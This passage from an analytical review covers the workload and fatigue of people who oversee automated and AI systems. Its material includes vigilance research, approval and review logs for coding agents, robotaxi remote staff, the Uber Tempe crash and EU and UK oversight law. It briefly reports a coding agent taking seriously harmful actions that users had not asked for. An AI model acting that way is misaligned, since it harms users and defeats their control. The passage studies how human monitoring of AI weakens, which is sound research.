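A model with both kinds of fatigue explained people's choices better than models with one kind or none. It also did best in a second experiment, in which 40 people could not choose whether to work and instead rated their tiredness after every trial. The size of the reward did not affect how tired they felt.

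This supports the general idea behind the decaying load, that the burden of a request depends on recent work and rest, but suggests that one variable may not be enough. If the load wears off completely, an operator counts as fresh after a long lunch break, however hard the morning was. Adding a second load that only a night's sleep can reset would correct this. The model also multiplies fatigue by the difficulty of the job, so tiredness adds most to the hardest requests, whereas in the worked example of a decaying load it added the same amount to every request.

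The main limitation is that the effort was physical, and operators rarely get tired from squeezing a handle. Hogan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms underlying the effects of physical fatigue on effort-based choice*, also found that tiring physical exertion makes further effort feel more burdensome. In 2018, *Quantifying the Motivational Effects of Cognitive Fatigue Through Effort-Based Decision Making* noted that researchers had found such a shift after physical work and lost sleep, but not yet after mental work. Müller, Milton and colleagues (2026), in *Computational signatures of exertion and rest underlie moment-to-moment dynamics of subjective perceptions*, apply the two-part model to ratings of how hard each trial felt, but their participants also squeezed a handle.

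The experiment also gives limited support for calling this fatigue "unrecoverable". The main round lasted about an hour and the rests came in units of five seconds, so a half-hour break like the one in Mackworth's study might have removed much of it. The researchers acknowledge that boredom or the passage of time could account for part of it.

### Students, short sessions and frequent signals

Many of these experiments tested students. Those in the drone experiment were about 20 years old on average and took part for course credit, so they had little reason to care whether a simulated tank was friendly. Professional operators have more at stake and more practice, and some critics argue that they can use their knowledge of the job to make up for declining attention. Others point out that real monitoring jobs include natural breaks, and that bare laboratory displays may cause much of the boredom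 that researchers measure.

Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, accept that such factors affect the size of the decline but argue that its underlying cause is real. They cite a review of military, medical, nuclear, air traffic and lifeguarding studies that found declines within 5 to 15 minutes. Vigilance declined even in experienced lifeguards, though experience affected how much. These findings are good evidence that the vigilance decrement is not limited to students.

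Their claim that time on task alone accounts for most of the variation in performance is less convincing. They base it on a statistic called partial eta squared, which they report often exceeded 0.70. But in experiments that test the same people repeatedly, this statistic normally leaves out stable differences between people. For example, time on task might account for 7 units of variation, random error for 3 and stable differences between people for 40. Partial eta squared would then be 7/(7 + 3), or 0.70, even though time on task accounted for only 14% of the total variation.

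The sessions were also short, with few lasting longer than two hours and many lasting under an hour. They can show how quickly an operator's attention fades, but not what happens in the seventh hour of a shift or after a week of night work. If short rests do not remove all fatigue, brief experiments will underestimate it.

Signals in these experiments were also far more common than failures are in many real jobs. Mackworth's pointer skipped 36 times an hour. In the drone experiment, even the better software made eight or nine mistakes on the tank task in two hours. If it had been wrong once in 1,000 proposals, a student would have seen one mistake about every 31 hours. According to the National Academies, people detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, so these experiments probably understate the share of failures a real operator would miss.

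This difference matters for people who check the output of AI. Sharpe and colleagues predict that as AI becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it will disengage and be least prepared when it fails. In the drone experiment, accuracy fell faster with the less reliable software, which seems to contradict this prediction. But the less reliable software was wrong in four cases out of ten and the more reliable in about one in eight, so students had plenty of errors to catch with either. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about a radiologist whose software errs once a week. Sharpe and colleagues call for studies of people who oversee AI-assisted diagnosis, and note that very little research covers teams, in which each person may assume that a colleague or the AI will catch the mistake.

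Earlier practice also affects how well people watch. In several studies that the National Academies describe, people who first practised with frequent signals did better in later tests than people who had practised with rare ones, whether signals in the test were frequent or rare. An operator's alertness may therefore depend on how often the system failed during training, which is much further back than any of the planning models go. Deliberate test failures during training may be useful, because they would give new operators more mistakes to practise on than a good system makes.

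## Records and surveys from deployed systems

Many people supervise automated systems at work, and the software logs much of what they do. But a log typically records only that someone clicked "yes", not how closely they looked, how tired they were or whether the answer was right. Surveys and interviews can show how the work feels, although people may be wrong about what is tiring them.

### What a 97% approval rate means

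Some of the largest records come from Claude Code, a program in which an AI agent writes and runs code on a developer's computer. Its maker, Anthropic, originally set it to ask for permission before each action. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the company suspects that many do so by reflex.

Users may well approve requests without looking, but their approval rate is poor evidence of it. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who catches every dangerous request and approves the rest has an approval rate of 99.9%, while one who approves everything without looking has a rate of 100%. Real users approve a smaller share of requests than either reviewer, so if dangerous requests are that rare, most refusals have nothing to do with danger. The users probably wanted the agent to do something else.

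Users reject plans much more often than permission requests. They turn down 39% of the plans an agent proposes for a whole task, so they don't approve whatever appears on the screen. The higher rejection rate doesn't show that they read plans more carefully, because a plan also contains more to disagree with.

Researchers can measure attention only by using requests with a known right answer. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier that Anthropic was preparing to use in place of permission requests blocked 89% of the same commands.

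The drop from 17% to 5% looks like a vigilance decrement, but the testers may just have learned how rare dangerous requests were, as participants in laboratory studies may do. After n cases without an event, a simple estimate of the chance that the next case will include it is 1/(n + 2). A tester using this rule should put the chance of a dangerous request at 1 in 7 after five harmless ones, and 1 in 52 after fifty. If reading a request properly always takes the same effort, it makes sense to read fewer of them properly as the session goes on.

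A break could help separate the two explanations. Mackworth's participants recovered completely after half an hour's rest, so tired testers should also improve after a break. Testers who had learned to expect harmless requests should improve much less.

Fatigue can't be the main problem in this study, however, because the testers caught only 17% of dangerous commands even early on, compared with 13.6% overall. They were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk, which probably made them less careful than real users. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it ran the study on its own product while planning to replace the requests.

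### From approving to interrupting

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), compared new users of Claude Code with experienced ones. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks something or gets interrupted.)

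Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: as users gain experience, they go from checking each action beforehand to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. In terms of levels of autonomy, they move from approval to supervision. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which is a good reason to doubt that they have simply stopped paying attention.

People also interrupt for reasons other than correcting mistakes. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to go on alone. Impatience could therefore explain some of the rise. The AI model Claude classified these interruptions, so the percentages depend on how well it did so.

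The experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Developers who found the agent tiring to supervise had probably used it less or stopped using it.

The logs also don't show whether these developers found supervision easier than approval. Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. If neither interrupts, a developer who watches every step of a 45-minute run leaves the same logs as one who spends it resting at lunch.

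Data from Anthropic's staff provide better evidence of sensible trust. Between August and December, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Fatigue alone would not explain why results improved as staff intervened less. Their burden probably fell, though the figures don't measure how much effort each remaining intervention took.

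Other users have turned the requests off. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point switched off permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with checks off. Gusto, one of its customers, adopted the classifier because frequent requests were pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. People might switch off requests because they are tired of them, because they have good reason to think them useless, or both.

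In August 2026, Anthropic began replacing the requests with the classifier by default. The requests return if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Users will therefore see fewer requests, but those they see will come when the agent is already having trouble.

Anthropic compared errors under the two arrangements by re-examining sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. People chose their own settings, and flagged sessions are not typical, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

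The company also says that business customers who use the classifier ship about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed code changes that a colleague usually reviews before they are added to the shared code. Saving developers from approving each action may therefore give their colleagues more to review.

### Twice as many changes per reviewer

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. The company provided the data but took no part in the analysis.

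By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. The researchers' main estimate of the gain associated with AI is smaller, 1.46 times, because it removes trends that affected everyone. Across the company, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled.

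The amount of work that arrived doubled, but people did not review all of it. The last column below is a rough calculation that combines this increase with changes in how reviewers handled the work.

| What happened to the pull request | Share before | Share after | Change in number per reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it | 89% | 68% | 1.5 times |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39% | 21% | 1.1 times |
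| A person approved it without comment | about 50% | about 50% | 2 times |
| Nobody reviewed it | 11% | 32% | 6 times |

The records of individual reviewers show the same pattern. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have done about the same amount of detailed work and handled the extra load in other ways. Automated reviewers took on some of it, as the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

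He and colleagues didn't measure strain, and it is hard to infer from these numbers because we don't know how carefully reviewers read the code they silently approved. If each silent approval took ten seconds, reviewers were hardly busier than before. If they read all the code first, they would have had about 3.5 times as many lines to read for these approvals, because the number of silent approvals doubled and the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

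Developers show some signs of working longer hours. They were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, and off-hours activity rose from 7% to 11%. But these figures cover writing code as well as reviewing it. They could also rise without anyone working longer, for example if an agent finished its work in the evening.

Errors did not visibly increase. The share of pull requests that undo an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers acknowledge that these measures miss many defects, incidents and changes that make code harder to maintain. The results are evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but a gradual decline could go unnoticed for longer than the study lasted.

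The researchers describe the share of pull requests that merged as essentially flat, though it went from 91% to 85%. That is a small change for the company's output, but it may matter more to reviewers. The unmerged share rose from 9% to 15%, and with 3.1 times the volume, this means about five times as many pull requests that never became part of the program. Reviewers may have spent time on many of them for nothing. (Some may only have been waiting for a decision when the study ended.)

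A silent approval could come from a worn-out reviewer or from one who sensibly trusted the author and the automated review. The fall in human review was also partly due to company policy. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through automatic review and approval, so nobody had to decide to skip them.

Reviewers didn't approve AI-written code more readily than other code, either. The study compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the target was announced, those labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from first review to merging. The delay could mean that these pull requests were harder to review or that they waited longer in a queue.

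### Whose work goes unreviewed

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. It counts a pull request as reviewed if someone other than the author gave it a formal review. The share reviewed stayed at about 80% for pull requests with no trace of AI, and was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with such traces.

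This gap disappears when the analysis weights the results by contributor, probably because a few people send many AI-written changes that nobody reviews. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to under 30%.

The company data also suggest that whether anyone reviews a change depends more on how much its author produces than on whether AI wrote it. AI-written pull requests there were no less likely to get a human review than other work by the same author. This is consistent with reviewers' time being the limit. If reviewers skipped changes because they trusted the AI, an author's AI-written changes should get fewer reviews than their other changes.

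Trust in the author could still explain some of the pattern. Even in early 2024, before the analysis could detect any AI-written pull requests, half of the fleet operators' changes were merged without review. Their colleagues may have known them well enough not to check everything.

### What reviewers report

Developers elsewhere also report having more to review. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% said that the number of pull requests needing review had increased since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% described the increase as moderate or significant. Respondents also complained of low-effort submissions from newcomers, which may take much longer to review than to produce.

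*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 42% of surveyed developers felt more pressure to review quickly than before, while 13% felt less. Interviewees said that the size and number of AI-driven changes strained their attention and led to shallow or missed reviews. These findings support the idea that at least some silent approvals come from overload, although the company study covered different developers.

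Interviewees also found it hard to decide how closely to read a change when they didn't know how the author had used AI. An author could remove much of this uncertainty by adding a sentence about what they had checked themselves. Without that sentence, each reviewer has to work out from the code what the author checked, or read everything as if nobody had checked it.

Developers reported some frustrations less often than before AI-assisted authoring: authors ignoring their comments, treating them with too little respect or repeating the same mistakes. Asking only whether review has got worse would hide these improvements. The earlier complaints also show that reviewing human work was already a strain.

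### Seventy people for 3,000 robotaxis

Self-driving taxis have remote staff who help when a car meets a situation it can't resolve. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey sent 14 questions about this work to seven US companies. His office says the staff give approvals or clarifications to the driving system, which remains responsible for driving.

Waymo (2026) had about 70 of these agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. They can't watch the road for each car, as a safety driver does. By the fan-out rule, 43 cars per agent is possible only if each car needs an agent for at most a 43rd of its time on the road. (The true limit is somewhat looser, because the whole fleet is unlikely to be driving at once.)

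Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the companies disclosed how often their remote staff intervene. Waymo's other figures give only an upper limit on the help per ride. The company has 70 agents on duty at all times, who together work 11,760 hours a week, and it provides over 400,000 rides a week. That leaves at most 1 minute 46 seconds of an agent's time per ride, including time spent waiting for a request.

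Very different jobs would fit within this limit. The table compares two invented ones.

| | Quiet job | Busy job |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the shift spent on requests | 10% | 80% |
| Length of a request | 1 minute | 20 seconds |
| Requests per agent per hour | 6 | 144 |
| Requests per ride | about 1 in every 6 rides | about 4 in every ride |

An agent in the quiet job spends most of the shift waiting and may have trouble staying alert. An agent in the busy job gets a new traffic problem every 25 seconds and has to understand each one from scratch. Both jobs could be exhausting, but they need opposite remedies, because adding staff would give agents in the busy job some relief and leave those in the quiet job with even less to do.

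To assess the burden, a regulator would need to know how many requests each agent handles, how long the requests last, and how long the agents' shifts and breaks are. The companies presumably log most of this already. Frequent requests would suggest that the cars are less capable than they seem, which may be one reason to keep the figures private. Axios reports that Markey has asked the federal road-safety regulator to investigate.

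Waymo does disclose its requirements for agents, who need a driving licence and must pass background checks, drug tests and tests of colour vision and spatial recognition. These requirements help to select suitable people, but we can't tell from them how tiring the job is.

Where the staff are located might affect their fatigue. About half are in the Philippines, where it is daytime during the American night. If Waymo has them cover the American night, fewer people have to work overnight. If it has the same number work American office hours, they are awake at the time of night when fatigue is worst.

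### A survey on "AI brain fry"

The Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,488 workers who use AI and published the results in *Harvard Business Review* in 2026. Hallsworth reports in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that workers who did a high degree of oversight had 12% more mental fatigue. The consultants call this "AI brain fry", which they define as mental fatigue that comes from overseeing AI systems and leads to more errors and intentions to quit.

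Participants described a "fog" or "buzzing" after intensive work with the tools, and reported headaches, slower decisions and difficulty concentrating. Some had to step away from the computer to recover. People who could confidently hand repetitive tasks to AI felt better. The survey suggests that the strain comes from checking AI's work rather than from using AI in general.

The size of a 12% effect is hard to judge because Hallsworth doesn't give the questions or the scale. If workers with little AI to oversee rated their fatigue at 3 on a five-point scale, those with a lot would be at 3.36, a noticeable but not dramatic difference. People with more AI to oversee may also have longer hours or more responsibility, and either could tire them. The survey can't separate these causes from the effect of oversight unless it adjusts for them.

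Fatigue ratings provide information that the logs lack. A person who sensibly trusts a reliable system should approve most of its actions and report little fatigue, while a worn-out person may also approve most of them but should report much more fatigue. Collecting approvals and ratings from the same people would help tell these cases apart, and planting a few known errors would show how well each person was checking, but none of these studies does all three.

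The consultancy also reports that productivity may start to fall once someone uses four or more AI tools at once. Like the limit on how many robots one person can run, this threshold doesn't account for how often each one needs attention. Four tools that each need attention twice a day are much easier to manage than two that need it every minute, so a firm that only capped the number of tools might gain little.

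Hallsworth argues that the same person can have too much to verify at one time of day and too little happening to keep them alert at another. These problems resemble the active and passive fatigue that researchers produced in driving simulators. A worker who spends the morning checking ten complicated reports and the afternoon approving routine ones might rate their fatigue as only moderate on average, even though both halves of the day were badly designed.

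Hallsworth also suggests that professionals may resent overseeing a machine that has taken over the interesting parts of their job, and may find fault with it out of boredom or ill will. This is speculation, but such objections would mislead a system that learns from overrides.

### Checking work one used to do oneself

The workshops by Faas and colleagues show on a small scale how people react to overseeing a task they used to do themselves. All twelve participants had marked student work before, but almost none had used AI for it. Most tried to mark every answer again, so they were doing the old job on top of the new one. Some said the layout of the answers had drawn them back into old habits.

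Participants reported feeling stressed, bored, tired or useless, for different reasons. One concentrated on answers that the AI had given full marks. This seemed efficient, but every correction took points away from a student, which made the participant feel bad. Another person in the same group looked for students the AI had wrongly failed, and had a better experience than the rest of the group.

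These two people had the same material and 20 minutes each, so a planner that counted time or corrections would treat their work as equally burdensome. The difference may lie in their personalities, since only one person in that group tried each approach. But it suggests that asking operators to look for errors whose correction helps someone is a simple way to make oversight more bearable. If the wrongly generous marks also matter, somebody still has to look for those.

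Some participants felt so responsible for mistakes that they would have finished the checking in their free time or at weekends. An employer who saw only the completed work would probably conclude that the workload was reasonable, and working-time records could easily omit the extra hours.

The groups then designed an interface on paper. They sorted answers so that people could start with unusual or borderline ones, or with those the AI was least confident about. Two groups left out the buttons for accepting or rejecting each answer, because the buttons would encourage people to mark everything again. One group separated finding errors from fixing them and added reminders to take breaks.

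These changes would probably reduce the effort, but nobody tested how many errors people would miss when using the designs. If an interface leads people to check fewer answers, a satisfaction survey won't show whether they are skipping ones that need checking. The groups also wanted to talk to other people doing the same job, which a firm can arrange without redesigning anything.

### Managers talking about operators

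For *Robot, Take the Joystick*, Smith, Mott and Williams interviewed five people in the space robotics industry in November 2023. NASA partly funded the study. Most of the interviewees had trained as engineers and now managed projects or companies, and only one had worked as a spacecraft operator. Their answers are therefore better evidence of how people choose a system's level of autonomy than of what it is like to work with such a system.

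One interviewee said that more autonomy "takes a lot of that burden off of the operator". Others talked mainly about what operators cost the organisation. One pointed out that human involvement can mean hiring and training dedicated staff for something that rarely happens. The organisation gets little in return for that money, and the staff spend long periods waiting while their skills fade.

They disagreed about whether autonomy saves money. One said building it in now would pay off later, while another compared it to spending $100 to save a nickel and called humans "the cheapest computers that we have". Several thought autonomy was worthwhile only if a company could use it on many missions, so operators are likely to do more of the work on one-off missions.

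Two companies gave people roles that the machine didn't need them to have. One kept some tasks for astronauts on a long mission so that they would feel involved. The other let people abort an operation so that they would trust the system more, although an abort at the wrong moment could make the situation more dangerous. A planner that assigned a positive cost to every human action would never give the astronauts their tasks. It would need to assign a negative cost to some work, at least for bored astronauts on a long mission.

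The account comes from a person who decided to include those tasks, so it doesn't establish whether the astronauts found them rewarding. Smith and colleagues recommend that future researchers ask operators for their views.

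## Accident investigations and legal duties

Accident investigators can sometimes explain why an operator missed a danger, because they can compare what the machine recorded with what the operator was doing at the same moment. This is rarely possible with approval logs and surveys. One of the most detailed investigations concerned the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

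### Six seconds in Tempe

The car was driving itself at about 44 mph on a lit road at night, with Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path across the road.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
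|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in its lane, and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in its path, and holds back emergency braking for one second | Looks up about a second before impact |
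| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |

Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard. The driver was supposed to take over during that second if the danger was real, but the car gave no alert when the delay began. If the car could no longer avoid a crash when the delay ended, it would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

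Uber's system also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, partly because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's path. Volvo's system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car below 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

With these protections gone, Vasquez was the last safeguard. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to prevent the crash. But Vasquez had spent 34% of the time the car was moving, or nearly 11 minutes, looking down towards the spot where she had put her phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input, and her phone had been streaming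 a television show for the whole trip.

### From two people to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat at the wheel and watched the road, while the other used a laptop to log anything unusual. After installing a tablet that made logging easier, Uber gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, such as Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

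The tablet made each log entry easier but left the operator with more to do overall. She had to watch the road with her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and look away whenever she logged something. She also no longer had a colleague who might have spotted a hazard or objected to the phone. Streetsblog, a transport news site, reports that Uber acknowledged underestimating how hard the job would be for its drivers.

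Uber allowed up to ten hours of driving, with a required break after at most four and a half hours. Few laboratory experiments on monitoring last even half the time allowed before a break. The company's only fatigue policy was a memo reminding supervisors that tired operators could go home without punishment.

Each car had a camera facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones. Nine lost their jobs and nine received more training. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash. She had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and Uber had given her a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative.

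### Causes and punishment

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car because she was distracted by her phone. It listed three failings by Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, meaning inadequate monitoring of a system that seldom fails. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB doesn't assign fault or legal liability, so its finding of probable cause doesn't determine who deserves punishment.

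Vasquez was the only defendant in the criminal case. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, Shepardson reported for Reuters. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday (2023). The original charge carried at least a year in prison, ABC15 reports, and under the plea agreement her offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

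### What one crash can show about burden

The investigation shows how separate decisions can add to one operator's work. Engineers delayed the braking to avoid false alarms, and managers removed the second person to run more cars. Together, these decisions left one person responsible for noticing a danger without help.

Nobody measured how hard Vasquez's job was. The NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. She had seven hours available for sleep the night before and had been driving for only about 45 minutes. This is reasonable evidence that she was not short of sleep, but it doesn't rule out the passive fatigue that Saxby and colleagues produced in simulated drives of under an hour.

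The show began streaming a few minutes before the car reached a public road, so fatigue from watching the road that evening cannot explain why the operator turned it on. Months of uneventful trips are a more likely explanation. The NTSB calls her long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. But she might have watched television in any dull job, and one person's behaviour is not enough to show which explanation is right.

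A second person in the car would plausibly have prevented the crash, but the crash itself doesn't prove this. A better test would compare how often operators used their phones when alone and when sitting beside a colleague. Uber's cameras had probably recorded both arrangements, so the company may have had the data without looking at it.

Accident reports also leave out operators who do the job well but suffer for it, such as someone who watches the road carefully for four hours and goes home exhausted.

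After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a required break after two. A new camera sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor. The NTSB said the second operator and the camera begin to address the failings in oversight. The time limit probably makes the work less tiring, but constant monitoring may add stress, and a camera that tracks gaze can miss a driver whose mind is wandering.

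### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) applies the comparison to accidents in which people wrongly blame a human who had little control over the automated system involved. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, says in a description of one of her talks that the moral crumple zone protects the technology "at the expense of the nearest human operator". Elish first posted the paper in 2016, before the Tempe crash.

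In some ways, Vasquez fits the description well. There is no sign that she had any say in the braking delay, the missing alert, the disabled Volvo system or the decision to leave her alone in the car. Her employer, Uber, made those choices, but only Vasquez received a criminal sentence. Uber faced other consequences, as Arizona suspended its permission to test and it closed its Tempe operation.

In the last few seconds, however, Vasquez had more control than anyone else, because she could have stopped the car by braking. She also broke a rule that Uber covered in training, and choosing to stream a show is different from losing concentration while trying to watch the road. Holding her partly responsible does not seem to be a mistake.

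A defender of Elish's idea could reply that Uber should have expected some operators to neglect such a monotonous job, especially after catching 18 of them with phones. This is a good reason to hold Uber responsible too, but it doesn't excuse Vasquez. The crumple zone idea is most convincing here as a criticism of the criminal case, which dealt only with her responsibility. It fits the NTSB's investigation much less well, because most of the findings concern Uber and the regulators.

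Suppose instead that a driver had put away the phone, tried to watch the road for four hours, and lost concentration just before Herzberg appeared. The car's records might look almost the same, and a prosecutor might still point out that the driver failed to brake. Elish's idea would apply much more strongly to this driver.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that people can oversee a system effectively only if they meet four conditions. The table applies these conditions to both drivers to show how they differ.

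| Condition | What the operator needs | Vasquez | The driver who tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A way to change what happens | Yes, the brake and the wheel | Yes |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge of the danger and what to do about it | A clear view if she had looked, but no timely alert | A clear view, but too little attention to use it |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action, carry it out and stay attentive | Probably, at least when she started the show | Not if the job was too dull for any normal person to stay attentive |
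| Fitting intentions | The wish to do the job properly | Apparently not | Yes |

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for reducing the risk. Their example of missing self-control is close to the Tempe case. Overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles may be so uneventful that a normal person cannot help letting their mind wander. If so, a driver who tried to stay attentive is not responsible for the lapse, but the oversight is still ineffective.

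Companies have a safety reason to care about the operator's burden. Sterz and colleagues say that exhaustion weakens an operator's self-control and epistemic access (what the operator can know about the situation), and that time pressure weakens epistemic access and sometimes causal power (the ability to change what happens). They recommend jobs that are motivating, satisfying and not overly demanding.

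Sterz and colleagues drew the conditions from philosophical argument and earlier research and did not test them experimentally. They also do not specify how much of each condition is enough, so a regulator would still need evidence to decide whether a driver has enough self-control after four hours of watching.

### Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops a high-risk AI system, and the deployer, which uses it. These roles correspond roughly to the designer and the deploying organisation. Uber was both in Tempe. (Cars themselves are largely outside these articles, because the EU approves vehicles under separate rules.)

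Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider can build in oversight measures, such as a stop button, or identify measures for the deployer to put in place. Where appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much;
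- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop it safely.

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need. A hospital that buys an AI system for sorting patients would not meet this requirement by assigning oversight to an untrained clerk who is afraid to overrule the system.

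Sterz and colleagues examined the text shortly before its final adoption. They found that it covers causal power and epistemic access fairly well, and self-control in part, but has no direct equivalent of fitting intentions. They call the list in Article 14 a loose collection and question why it singles out over-reliance when exhaustion and motivation also affect oversight. They expect that courts will have to decide what "effective" means, even with technical standards to guide companies.

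No court has had to do so under these duties, because they do not yet apply. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had delayed the duties for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

Neither article sets a limit on how much one person can oversee. Suppose the hospital has a trained doctor check 100 of the system's decisions in a 400-minute shift, then raises the number to 200. The doctor has two minutes for each decision instead of four, but the same training, authority and stop button. To object, the doctor would have to argue that the oversight is no longer effective, or that "support" includes enough time. Both arguments seem reasonable, but the doctor could not point to a number in the Act.

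Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets a minimum number of reviewers in one case. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, at least two competent people must generally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. This protects the person identified and could help operators by sharing responsibility between them. But if the deployer adds the second check without hiring more staff, the same team has twice as many checks to do.

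### The UK Automated Vehicles Act

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as driving itself only if nobody has to monitor it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. While an authorised self-driving feature is on, the person in the driving seat is a "user-in-charge" and is generally not criminally liable for how the car drives. The "authorised self-driving entity", a company such as the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for how it drives.

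The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive. The car can alert them to take over within a set period, and once that period ends, they are liable for the driving again. They can therefore stop watching the road but cannot go to sleep. How tiring this is will probably depend on how frequent the alerts are and how long the period is.

The Act's new immunity would not have protected Vasquez, because her car needed constant monitoring. Drivers of these less capable systems have the most tiring form of supervision and keep full legal responsibility.

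For journeys without a user-in-charge, the Act provides for licensed companies to oversee the vehicles. It leaves most of the companies' detailed duties to regulations, which could in principle limit how many cars each remote worker handles. The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it needs further regulations before it can take effect. In 2025 the government said it aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

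### Requiring an operator without limiting the load

Arizona's rules at the time of the crash came closest to requiring only that an operator be present. A March 2018 order required companies testing cars with nobody inside to give the state a written statement that the cars met certain safety and legal requirements. Companies testing with a person inside were exempt, so Uber submitted nothing, even though nobody had checked whether its operator could do the job.

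The NTSB recommended that Arizona require companies to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators before testing automated cars. It also asked the federal road-safety regulator to check that such plans include adequate monitoring of operators. Both measures would require more than having someone sit in the car, but a company could meet them with a camera and a warning chime, without changing operators' hours.

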